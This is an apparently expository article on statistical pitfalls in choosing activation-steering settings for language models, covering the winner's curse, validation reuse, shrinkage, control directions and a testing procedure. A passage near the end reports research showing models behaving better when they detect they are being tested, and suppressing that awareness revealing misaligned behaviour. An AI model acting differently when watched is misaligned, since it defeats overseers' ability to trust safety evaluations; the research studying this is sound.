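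Top scorers' scores cover a narrower range, which lowers the correlation among them, so a lower correlation isn't harmful in itself. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that with normal distributions the goal G can keep rising while this correlation goes to zero. G and ξ don't have to be independent, as long as ξ varies less than G.

Real proxies can do worse than that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) optimised language models against a learned reward and found that the true reward did not always rise with it. Independent normal noise can't cause this, so either the noise had a different distribution or something else went wrong. Optimisation may have moved outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls extremal Goodhart. Raising the steering strength can easily do the same, since a judge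 may then give credit to looping text.

A single bad candidate can spoil the selection even when the proxy correlates well with the true effect. Suppose the two are jointly normal with ρ = 0.9 for 99 of 100 candidates. The last candidate breaks the model's output, and its true effect is 2 standard deviations below average, but its proxy score is 4 above. The correlation over all 100 is still about 0.75, for which the formula predicts a gain of almost 1.9 standard deviations. In fact, the researcher will nearly always pick the broken candidate and lose 2 standard deviations.

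### The winner's curse

Suppose the metric measures the target behaviour directly, and each candidate's score is its true value plus a random error that averages zero. A candidate with a favourable error is more likely to be chosen, so the winner's score tends to overstate its true value.

The effect is easiest to see when there is nothing to find. Take 110 settings that all have a true accuracy of 0.80, and test each on 50 questions. The standard error of each score is

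√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057

For 110 candidates κ is 2.54, so if the errors are independent, the expected best score is about 0.80 + 2.54 × 0.057, or 0.94 (0.93 by the exact binomial calculation). On new questions the selected setting would average 0.80, like every other setting. The apparent improvement of 13 or 14 points comes entirely from choosing the highest score.

Using four times as many questions halves the overstatement. Cutting the number of candidates helps much less, since even the best of ten such settings would score about 0.89.

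In a real search, the 110 settings are usually tested on the same questions, and similar settings lead to many of the same correct answers. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of r with one another, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − r). Only the part of the error that differs between settings affects which one scores highest, so an easy set of questions, which raises every score together, has no effect on the choice. If all 110 settings produced identical answers, the best score would be correct on average, but the choice between them would be arbitrary.

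Such similarity can be large. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. This is a correlation of about 0.6. If the 110 settings were equally correlated, the best would score about 0.89 instead of 0.94.

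### When some candidates really are better

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that also covers candidates of unequal quality. Let true effects have a standard deviation of s, and let e be the standard deviation of the error that differs between candidates. The reliability of the scores is the share of their spread that comes from real differences:

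h² = s² / (s² + e²)

The best of K candidates leads the average score by √(s² + e²) κ_K. On average, a share h² of this lead is real, and the overstatement is the rest:

(1 − h²) √(s² + e²) κ_K

When s is zero, this becomes e κ_K, as in the example of equal settings. The part of the lead that is real matches the earlier formula ρσκ, because the correlation between an unbiased but noisy measure and the truth is h.

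Combining the formulas shows how more data affects each kind of failure. In this invented example, 110 independent settings have an average true accuracy of 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.05. In the last column, the researcher chooses by an equally noisy proxy that would have a correlation of only 0.3 with the target even if it were measured perfectly.

| Questions per setting | Best score on the target | True accuracy of that setting | True accuracy when choosing by the proxy |
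|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

If the measure is sound, testing the candidates on more questions lowers the reported score but leads to a better choice. Selecting by the weak proxy misses most of the possible improvement, even with unlimited data.

Hu and Tang tested the formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of tasks. Researchers choose among steering vectors in the same way. Hu and Tang also scored the rewrites on 600 other tasks to estimate their true quality. When they selected using 16 tasks, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead over the other rewrites was real, depending on the setting. The formula predicted this share with an average error of 6 percentage points, but overestimated it when a few rewrites were disastrous.

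The main experiment was pre-registered, with its design and hypotheses fixed in advance. The final score overstated accuracy on the other tasks by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. In one setting with 16 tasks, selection scores rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the other tasks fell by 0.6 points.

The formula describes the highest-scoring candidate whether or not the researcher adopts it. Adopting a candidate only if it beats the current one creates more bias when most changes are harmful. Suppose an intervention lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the measurement has a standard error of 5 points. The intervention will appear to help 16% of the time, by an average of 2.6 points.

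### Using the same validation set again

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that choosing a model on a validation set can overfit substantially, though researchers often assume it can't. Even an unbiased selection criterion varies from sample to sample, so a search will favour candidates that score well by chance. They conclude that low variance in the criterion is at least as important as low bias.

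The problem can get worse when each round of candidates depends on earlier scores. A researcher might use the same 50 questions to choose a layer, then a strength, then which examples to build the vector from. Mania and colleagues give the largest likely error as roughly √(log k / n) for k candidates fixed in advance and n questions. If later candidates depend on earlier results, the error can be as large as √(k/n), which grows much faster with k.

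Suppose 100 classifiers guess at random on 1,000 yes/no questions. The best one will score about 54%. If a researcher reverses the answers of every classifier that scored below 50% and then takes a majority vote of all 100, the vote will score about 60% on the same questions, because it combines a little luck from each classifier. On new questions, both the best classifier and the vote would score about 50%.

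*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes revealing less about the held-out data. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a candidate's average score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only that they agree. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The researcher then learns too little about individual held-out examples to fit them. The number of safe comparisons can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the number of times the researcher overfits grows no faster than the square of that size. With the 32 or 50 prompts common in steering experiments, noise large enough to hide the influence of single prompts would probably also hide the differences between good settings.

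Reusing a test set has often done less harm than the worst case allows. Mania and colleagues report that newly built test sets for ImageNet revealed little or no overfitting from almost a decade of reuse. One explanation is that the models tested were similar to each other. Another, from the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), is that researchers tend to publish only clear improvements and so react less to small chance differences. But the ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, about a thousand times as many examples as a typical free-text steering test.

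Hu and Tang found that reusing tasks can also partly limit the overstatement it causes. A lucky winner has an inflated score, which later candidates must beat on the same tasks. With 16 tasks, the measured gains of candidates that replaced an earlier winner were 5.2 points too high, compared with a predicted 9.7 for fresh tasks. The inflated score may prevent some false improvements, but it may also keep a lucky candidate in place when a better one comes along.

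### Ten "bias heads" from a changed pipeline

Analysis choices unrelated to sampling can also change which candidates are selected. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examines a method that attributes social bias to particular attention heads and then switches them off. The model answers questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counts as unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines to. The method scores each head by how strongly its output points along a reference direction, then selects heads that rank in the top 20 for unfair answers but not for fair ones. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it selected 10 of the 784 heads.

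The original description didn't say which layer the reference direction should come from. Alam's saved selection used the final layer, while the pipeline described in the paper used each head's own layer. When Alam repeated the selection with the described pipeline, only 3 of the 10 saved heads were recovered. Changing only the reference direction to the final layer recovered 7, and using the saved average scores recovered all 10. Three matches are far more than the roughly 0.1 expected by chance, but a researcher who treated either list as "the bias heads" would miss most of the heads on the other.

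Sampling noise doesn't explain the difference, because maps of head scores from two halves of the data agreed closely (reliability 0.95). More questions would therefore have made each list more stable without showing which was right.

The choice affected the conclusion too. The unmodified Qwen model gave unfair answers to 76.2% of the questions it answered clearly. Switching off the saved heads changed this to 77.5%, essentially no effect, while switching off the heads selected with the other reference raised it to 87.3%. Alam also switched off ten random sets of heads from the same layers as the saved ones. Among the nine sets that left the output usable, the rate ranged from 64.1% to 100%. Reporting only the best of these random sets would have suggested a 12-point reduction in bias.

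No selected set credibly reduced the rate in Qwen or Llama. One set appeared to lower it by 12.7 points in Llama, but 31% of the answers were too unclear to classify, so Alam excluded that set.

The head scores were reliable, but it is also doubtful that they measure bias. Qwen's map of head scores correlated at −0.95 with a map based on answer length, which seemed to show that the method detected short answers. Alam then varied the prompts to break the link between length and fairness. When the prompt asked for one short sentence, length explained only 1% of the variation in the scores. Across four prompts, the choice of prompt explained 64%. Even with the prompt fixed, Alam couldn't separate unfairness from mentions of a group's name, because the labelling rule relied on those names.

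### Why some gains survive selection

Despite the winner's curse, a selected candidate's gain can carry over to new data. In Raj's multiple-choice experiment, the average gain was 0.125 on validation questions and 0.124 on test questions, so selection caused almost no visible inflation.

Low noise is part of the reason. The validation and test gains for a setting differed by 0.019 on average, which implies an error of about 0.017 in each if the errors are normal and equally large. Even choosing the best of 81 equally good, independent combinations of layer and strength would then overstate the gain by only about 0.04 on average. Raj compared each steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same question and averaged probabilities, which usually vary less than counts of right and wrong answers.

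The design probably accounts for the rest. The nine layers were adjacent and the nine strengths used the same vector, so their errors would have been highly correlated. Steering at strength 2 also has a different real effect from steering at strength 0.5, which raises the reliability h². Limits on capability loss, which Raj measured on separate data, restricted the choice of strength too, so a setting that won because a stronger one failed a science test wasn't selected for a lucky behaviour score.

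*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) is a second favourable case. It compared sources of activations for building steering vectors, choosing the layers and strength on validation questions and testing them on separate questions. Across five random splits, the best source raised steering success over the baseline source by 0.25 for Llama and 0.41 for Qwen, with intervals well above zero. Differences this large are hard to attribute to selection.

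Both experiments are good evidence that a careful search can find gains that hold on new questions of the same kind. But such gains may not carry over to written answers, as with Raj's hallucination vectors.

### Correcting the reported effect

The simplest statistical correction is shrinkage, which pulls each score towards the average in proportion to its unreliability:

corrected score = average + h² (score − average)

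In the invented example with 50 questions, the scores have a variance of 0.0073, of which 0.0048 comes from sampling error. The remaining 0.0025 comes from real differences between candidates, so h², the real share of the variance, is 0.34. Shrinking the best score of 0.82 toward the mean of 0.60 gives 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.22, or about 0.67, which matches the true value in the table. If every candidate has the same number of questions, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so it corrects the reported score without changing which candidate is chosen.

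In one of Hu and Tang's tests with 16 tasks, shrinkage reduced the average overstatement of the winners' lead from 5.0 points to 0.6. It was less dependable in complete runs, where it removed most of the bias on average but left errors from −8.5 to 5.8 points in particular settings, because shrinkage can't detect an error that all candidates share. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh tasks removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. But 64 tasks are still too few to confirm a gain of a few points, which Hu and Tang estimate would take a few hundred.

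The best correction depends on what the researcher wants to know. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish how much the winning score overstates the winner's true value from how much it overstates the best candidate's true value. Suppose the winning score is 0.94, the winner's true accuracy is 0.80 and the best candidate's is 0.83. The score overstates the winner's accuracy by 0.14 and the best candidate's by 0.11. The difference, 0.03, is the regret, which is the accuracy lost by not selecting the best candidate.

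In their simulations, no correction was best for every purpose. When candidates were similar, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value. Cross-fitting chooses a winner on one part of the data, measures it on another, then swaps the parts and averages the results. When one candidate was much better, the uncorrected score worked best, because there was little selection bias to remove and a correction adds variance. They recommend choosing by the ordinary averages over all the data to minimise regret.

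Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a related method, SIREN, which estimates the value of a whole selection procedure instead of one winner. It starts with a fixed shortlist and a set of fresh questions. It repeatedly splits the questions, uses one part to weight the candidates, and measures their weighted average score on the other part. Its confidence intervals account for how the weights would change with different questions.

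SIREN's estimate may not describe the candidate a researcher actually uses. The main experiments weighted each candidate in proportion to exp(score), with scores between 0 and 1. A candidate scoring 0.9 therefore got only 1.22 times the weight of one scoring 0.7, so the result was close to a plain average over the shortlist. Sharper weights would come closer to choosing only the top-scoring candidate, but the proof behind the intervals requires a smooth rule, so it doesn't directly cover that choice.

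## Procedures for choosing interventions

To improve the choice of intervention as well as the estimate of its effect, a researcher has to decide before searching how to divide the data and which measurements to use. This procedure combines precautions from several experiments. The compute estimates assume one behaviour and the search that Hundia and colleagues ran, with 22 layers, 5 strengths and 32 validation prompts.

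| Step | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the behaviour and the acceptable side effects | Counting a different effect as success | Planning time and extra tests |
| 2. Split the data by topic or source | Relying on a cue that all the examples share | Less data for building the vector, and noisier scores |
| 3. Shortlist 15 of the 110 settings with a cheap proxy | Spending most of the budget on poor settings | Little computation, but it may discard the best setting |
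| 4. Choose among the shortlist on generated answers, and try one rejected layer | Letting the proxy's errors decide | 480 answers for the shortlist and 160 for the rejected layer |
| 5. Check fluency, and check the judge against people | Choosing broken text that the judge rates highly | A second judgement per answer and a few hundred human ratings |
| 6. Freeze the setting and test it once on new prompts | Reporting luck or general disruption as success | 600 answers for three conditions on 200 prompts, and 640 for 20 control directions on 32 prompts |
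| 7. Report the result without choosing again | Repeating the test until something passes | Sometimes having no usable intervention |

The three conditions in step 6 are the chosen intervention, the unsteered model and a plain prompt. The whole procedure takes 1,880 answers, whereas searching all 110 settings and then running the same final test would take 4,760.

### Defining success first

A model that is "less sycophantic" might correct users who are wrong, or it might contradict everyone. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested for this difference in *SteerCheck*, using 64 facts and two prompts for each, one in which the user states a wrong answer and one in which the user states the right answer. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite against sycophancy and calculated two scores for each model from the probabilities of supplied answers.

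In all four combinations, steering raised the score when the user was wrong, which is the usual measure of success. In three of them, it also lowered the score when the user was right, so the vector seems to have made the models more likely to disagree. Setting a limit in advance on how far the score could fall when the user was right would have ruled out those three.

Researchers also need to set limits on other side effects before they see the results. With 15 independent tests at the 5% level, a harmless intervention has a 54% chance of failing at least one. A researcher who picks the tests afterwards can make almost any intervention look safe or harmful. Yang and colleagues saved compute in SteerScope, their suite of 15 steering metrics, by running the less demanding capability and safety tests on all 500 concepts and the more demanding ones on a fixed set of 50.

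The test should also last as long as the intended use. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, steered Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations on five concepts. With a difference-in-means vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and on concept fell from 36% in the first turn to 10% in the last. With a system prompt, it fell from 91% to 71%.

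### Splitting by topic or source

If all the examples come from one source, a random split puts the same quirks into the building, validation and test sets. Xenos and colleagues showed the effect of one such quirk by building vectors for ten concepts from examples that were about 90% on one topic. The vectors, measured from the average of several concepts, pointed mostly in the topic's direction (cosine similarity 0.85), and their steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Validation prompts with the same skew might not have revealed the problem.

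Holding out whole topics or sources reveals such failures. In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues did this with languages, building vectors in English and testing them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For difference-in-means vectors on Gemma-2-2B, the gain in concept score was about 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. The overall gain fell to 46% of its size in English, whereas a prompt kept all of its gain. Testing only in English would have missed most of the loss of fluency, and so would scoring only the concept in the other languages.

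Holding out data can also guard against overfitting the design of the search. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) developed a way to choose SAE features using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They tuned it on seven forums and one layer, and held out four other forums and a second layer.

Splitting by source makes test results less precise. Prompts from one source tend to give similar results, so 200 test prompts from four sources contain less information than 200 unrelated ones. Confidence intervals should account for this by resampling whole sources, but this method works poorly with only four.

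### Spending answers on a shortlist

Testing 15 settings instead of 110 cuts the number of answers by 86%, from 3,520 to 480. The loss in quality can be small because a full search has few answers for each setting.

Suppose the settings' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 0.3. The proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with the true scores. If the settings are independent and everything is normally distributed, the expected gain over an average setting is approximately:

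| Settings tested on generated answers | Prompts each | Total answers | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 110 | 32 | 3,520 | 0.087 |
| 15 at random | 32 | 480 | 0.060 |
| 15 chosen by the proxy | 32 | 480 | 0.090 |
| 15 at random | 234 | 3,510 | 0.081 |
| 15 chosen by the proxy | 234 | 3,510 | 0.111 |

The best of the 110 settings would gain 0.127. A mediocre proxy therefore matches the full search with about a seventh of the answers, and beats it if the researcher uses the remaining answers to test more prompts. Even with a correlation of 0.3, the 480-answer shortlist would gain about 0.080. The proxy gives this advantage only if it correlates positively with the true scores across the settings for this behaviour. A proxy that consistently favours the wrong layers would do worse than a random shortlist.

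Jørgensen and Hansen used a shortlist of this kind. They measured how well each feature's activity matched the tags that users had given their posts, removed features with low output scores (the test that Arad and colleagues proposed), and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. For each pair, they then generated 400 answers, one for each combination of 20 instructions and 20 strengths. They used cross-validation, repeatedly choosing a strength on some of the instructions and scoring it on the rest. This reuses the same answers, so they didn't need to generate more.

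### Checking what the proxy rejected

To check whether the proxy excluded a better candidate, researchers need to generate answers for a random sample of the rejected candidates as well as for the shortlist. In a search over layers, the sample should consist of whole layers, each tested at all five strengths, because a good layer can look poor at the wrong strength. Testing one rejected layer requires 160 answers.

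Testing one rejected layer gives weak evidence for a single behaviour, but the evidence accumulates when a researcher uses the same proxy repeatedly. If a quarter of the rejected layers would beat the shortlist's winner, a random sample of one rejected layer for each of ten behaviours would include at least one better layer 94% of the time. The ten shortlist searches and their checks would take 6,400 answers, compared with 35,200 for ten full searches.

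The sample can also be used to compare average scores, which is steadier than looking for a single missed winner. If the rejected layers score about as well on average as the shortlisted ones, the proxy is adding nothing, even if the best layer happened to be on the shortlist. A random sample is much less likely to reveal a single missed winner. If only one of the 19 rejected layers is better, a random sample of one will include it about 5% of the time.

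If a rejected setting wins, the researcher can adopt it as long as the test set is still unused. The sampled settings also have noisy scores, so after a narrow win it is better to generate more answers for both settings before choosing between them.

### Fluency gates and judges

A fluency gate such as Hundia and colleagues' threshold of more than 28 fluent answers out of 32 will sometimes pass or reject the wrong settings, because it relies on so few answers. A setting that produces fluent text 95% of the time would pass with a probability of about 93%, and one that does so only 80% of the time would pass with a probability of about 9%. Hundia and colleagues observed that most of their settings were either almost always fluent or mostly broken, so few were near the threshold. The final test should still measure fluency again, because a search over many settings favours those that passed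 by luck.

An automatic judge also needs to meet a minimum level of agreement with human raters. Luo and colleagues decided in advance that their judge, a Gemma model, would need a macro-F1 of at least 0.80 against three human raters. It reached 0.562, so they based their main free-text conclusions on the human ratings and treated results that depended on the judge as descriptive only.

Those ratings reversed the ranking given by the scores based on the probabilities of complete answer choices, which had favoured Qwen over DeepSeek. When the user was wrong, the vector raised DeepSeek's rate of correct answers by 17.2 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 4.7, and it didn't reduce accuracy when the user was right. Qwen's rate rose by only 1.6 points, with a lower limit of −9.4. The probability-based scores would therefore have picked the wrong model to steer, although the comparison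 covers just two models and answers of at most 64 tokens.

Xenos and colleagues found better agreement between their judge and people. They asked 23 people to rate 296 answers, and the people ranked five methods in the same order as the judge, although the judge was stricter about fluency. Agreement on the order of methods doesn't guarantee agreement on the best steering strength. The rated sample should therefore include strongly steered and broken answers, which are most likely to show whether the judge is too lenient towards damaged text.

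### Random directions and shuffled labels

Steering may change an answer because the vector represents the intended behaviour, or because any large enough vector disturbs the model. Control vectors help distinguish these explanations, and the simplest is a random vector of the same length.

Beating a random direction is necessary but not sufficient for choosing a steering vector. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task. In a Qwen model, the task's own vector had a normalised effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random direction, but three non-random comparison directions had effects of 0.612 to 0.665. In a Llama model, the task's vector scored 0.824 and no comparison direction scored above 0.085. Both vectors would have passed a test that used only the random direction.

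Shuffled labels are a harder control to get right, because randomly reversing pairs before building the vector doesn't always remove the behaviour as intended. If every pair had the same difference d, the shuffled average would be a multiple of d, and rescaling it to the original length would give either the original vector or its exact reverse.

Luo and colleagues derived an approximate measure of this problem. Let d_i be the difference for pair i, and u the direction of the ordinary average. The standard deviation of the cosine similarity between shuffled vectors and the real one is about

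A = √(mean of (d_i · u)²) / √(mean of ‖d_i‖²)

The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more examples doesn't fix the control. For one anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. About a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one.

This may explain why shuffled-label vectors in Raj's experiment had almost no effect on average but were the hardest controls to beat at individual settings. If some shuffled vectors point in nearly the same direction as the real one and others in nearly the opposite direction, their average effect can be close to zero while the strongest ones come close to the real effect.

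### Matching the disruption

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues therefore matched controls by their effect on unrelated prompts:

κ = E[KL(p ‖ p_steered)]

p and p_steered are the next-token probabilities without and with steering. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far p_steered departs from p, and E is the average over neutral prompts. At low steering strengths, κ grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples κ. For each direction, Luo and colleagues searched for a strength that put κ between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at any behaviour scores.

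They compared the anti-sycophancy vector with 960 matched controls. The vector raised the logit difference by 4.23 on average.

| Control directions | 95th percentile of their effects | Stronger than the real vector | Cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
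| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

The random directions still raised the score by an average of 1.12, about a quarter of the real vector's effect. Someone who compared the steered model only with the unsteered model would attribute this increase to the anti-sycophancy direction. In Raj's experiment, the average effect of random controls was close to zero, but Raj pooled results from steering towards each behaviour and steering away from it. A disturbance that always raised the score would count as a gain when steering towards the behaviour and a loss when steering away, so the two could cancel out.

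The four shuffled vectors that beat the real one had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they are close to being copies of it and are weak evidence against it. Across all 960 controls, directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 already produced 73% of the real vector's effect. That makes it hard to claim that the vector is uniquely linked to sycophancy. It helps someone who only wants an intervention that works, because modest errors in the direction reduce the effect only slightly. The finding comes from one behaviour at one layer, measured in logits.

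A strict test needs many controls. With B control directions, of which b do at least as well as the real vector, the p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1), so 20 controls can't give a value below 4.8%. Luo and colleagues wanted significance at 1% after correcting for three kinds of control, which takes at least 299 controls of each kind. Generating 32 answers per control would then require 28,704 answers, eight times as many as the full search over layers and strengths. Testing 20 controls on free-text answers is enough to catch a vector that does little more than disturb the model, and a larger set can be scored with a metric that takes less compute.

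### Comparing with a prompt

Steering may be unnecessary if an instruction produces the same behaviour with less damage. Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches in *AxBench*, using a language model to write a prompt for each concept. Prompting averaged 0.894 out of 2, and three kinds of fine-tuning scored 0.615 to 0.741. The best steering method, a trained vector called ReFT-r1, scored 0.543, more than twice the score for difference in means.

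Later methods have narrowed the gap with prompting. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) trained vectors on preferred and rejected answers and came closer to prompting on four sizes of Gemma model. Jørgensen and Hansen's selected SAE features scored almost as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method, but below prompting. A newer method, A-PSR, beat prompting on the *AxBench* score but caused more side effects in SteerScope's wider tests.

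The result also depends on the behaviour. Xenos and colleagues built vectors that keep only the directions along which the target concept varies more than other concepts do. They call the method CCS, and these are its results on Gemma-2-9B:

| Test | Unsteered | Prompt | Difference in means | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AxBench* concepts (0 to 2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Truthful and informative answers (0 to 100) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |
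| Personality traits (0 to 100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Emotions (0 to 100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |

Prompting won only on *AxBench*, where many concepts are topics that a model can simply mention. The other rows probably overstate how well steering compares with prompting, because Xenos and colleagues tuned the steering settings for each concept but used one short instruction as the prompt. On truthfulness, their prompt did worse than no prompt, which suggests that a better prompt was possible. A fair comparison would tune the prompt similarly, by trying several wordings on the validation set.

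A researcher may still prefer steering when prompting scores higher. In the 2025 study of preference-trained vectors, the vectors used to suppress a concept withstood attacks that got around prompt-based defences. CCS also ended ahead of the system prompt in the 20-turn conversations, with 80% of replies fluent and on concept compared with 71%.

### Freezing and testing once

After choosing a setting, the researcher should keep the layer, strength, vector, judge and pass mark fixed, as in Raj's frozen test. The final comparison should use the same prompts with and without steering and report a confidence interval for the difference. If the difference per prompt has a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% interval is about ±0.10 with 32 prompts and ±0.04 with 200. Ten answers to each of 20 prompts don't count as 200 prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar.

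If the intervention fails, trying the next candidate on the same test set turns the test into another round of selection. If five useless interventions each have an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass. The researcher can start again with new test prompts, but should also report the first failure.

Luo and colleagues' anti-sycophancy vector failed the test they had registered in advance, partly because its p-value against shuffled labels was 0.016 and the limit was 0.01. They later found that many shuffled vectors resembled the real one, which might have explained the failure, but they left the verdict unchanged. To check that the test was passable, they also ran it on vectors that made text continue in French, and these passed in both Qwen and DeepSeek. Without such a check, a failure may only mean that the test had too little data.

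### How developers choose

Common practice is simpler than this procedure. A well-known example is persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for traits such as evil and sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a written description of a trait, derives a candidate vector at each layer from the model's average activations, and selects the layer where steering has the strongest effect. This choice is based on behaviour instead of a proxy, but the layer with the strongest effect may not have the fewest side effects.

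Other papers do not search for a layer. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used layers 16 and 20, based on earlier findings, and chose a steering strength for each trait that kept the text coherent. It checked its judge against human ratings and a second judge model. Xenos et al. and Yang et al. also fixed one layer per model. Using a fixed layer requires no computation to select it and reduces the risk of picking one that scores well by chance, though it may be a poor layer for a particular behaviour.

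AI companies also steer models as part of safety testing. A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, so developers suppress the internal signs of this awareness and repeat the test. *Balancing rigor and utility* reports that subtracting a vector for evaluation awareness from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to 8%. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* quotes the system card (the developer's published safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes a similar experiment over a range of alignment tests.

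Such a result can't be interpreted without controls. If an unrelated vector that disrupts the model equally also produces 8%, the increase is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. A neutral vector may be hard to find. A replication on the open-weight model GLM-5 cast doubt on the standard practice of using random or unrelated vectors as neutral controls, according to gentic.news. Averaging over many controls that disrupt the model as much as the steering vector does would be safer than relying on one supposedly neutral vector.

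### When full testing isn't worth it

Testing every candidate fully is often a poor use of effort. Searching all 110 settings for ten behaviours on five models would take 176,000 answers and twice as many judgements. Much of that work would go into comparing settings that differ by less than the judge can measure. If three neighbouring layers score within a few points of each other, any of the three is a reasonable choice.

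Trying more settings also makes it more likely that the search will select a setting that the judge overrates. Filtering first with a proxy whose errors are unrelated to the judge's can remove some of those settings, and the money saved on generation can pay for human ratings.

A proxy may be enough for exploratory work. A researcher looking for ideas can try vectors on a few prompts, because a mistake wastes only the time until the next test. If the question is how a layer affects the next token, logits already measure the outcome of interest. Testing generated answers becomes much more important when the researcher wants to claim that an intervention changes behaviour, or when other people will rely on the intervention.
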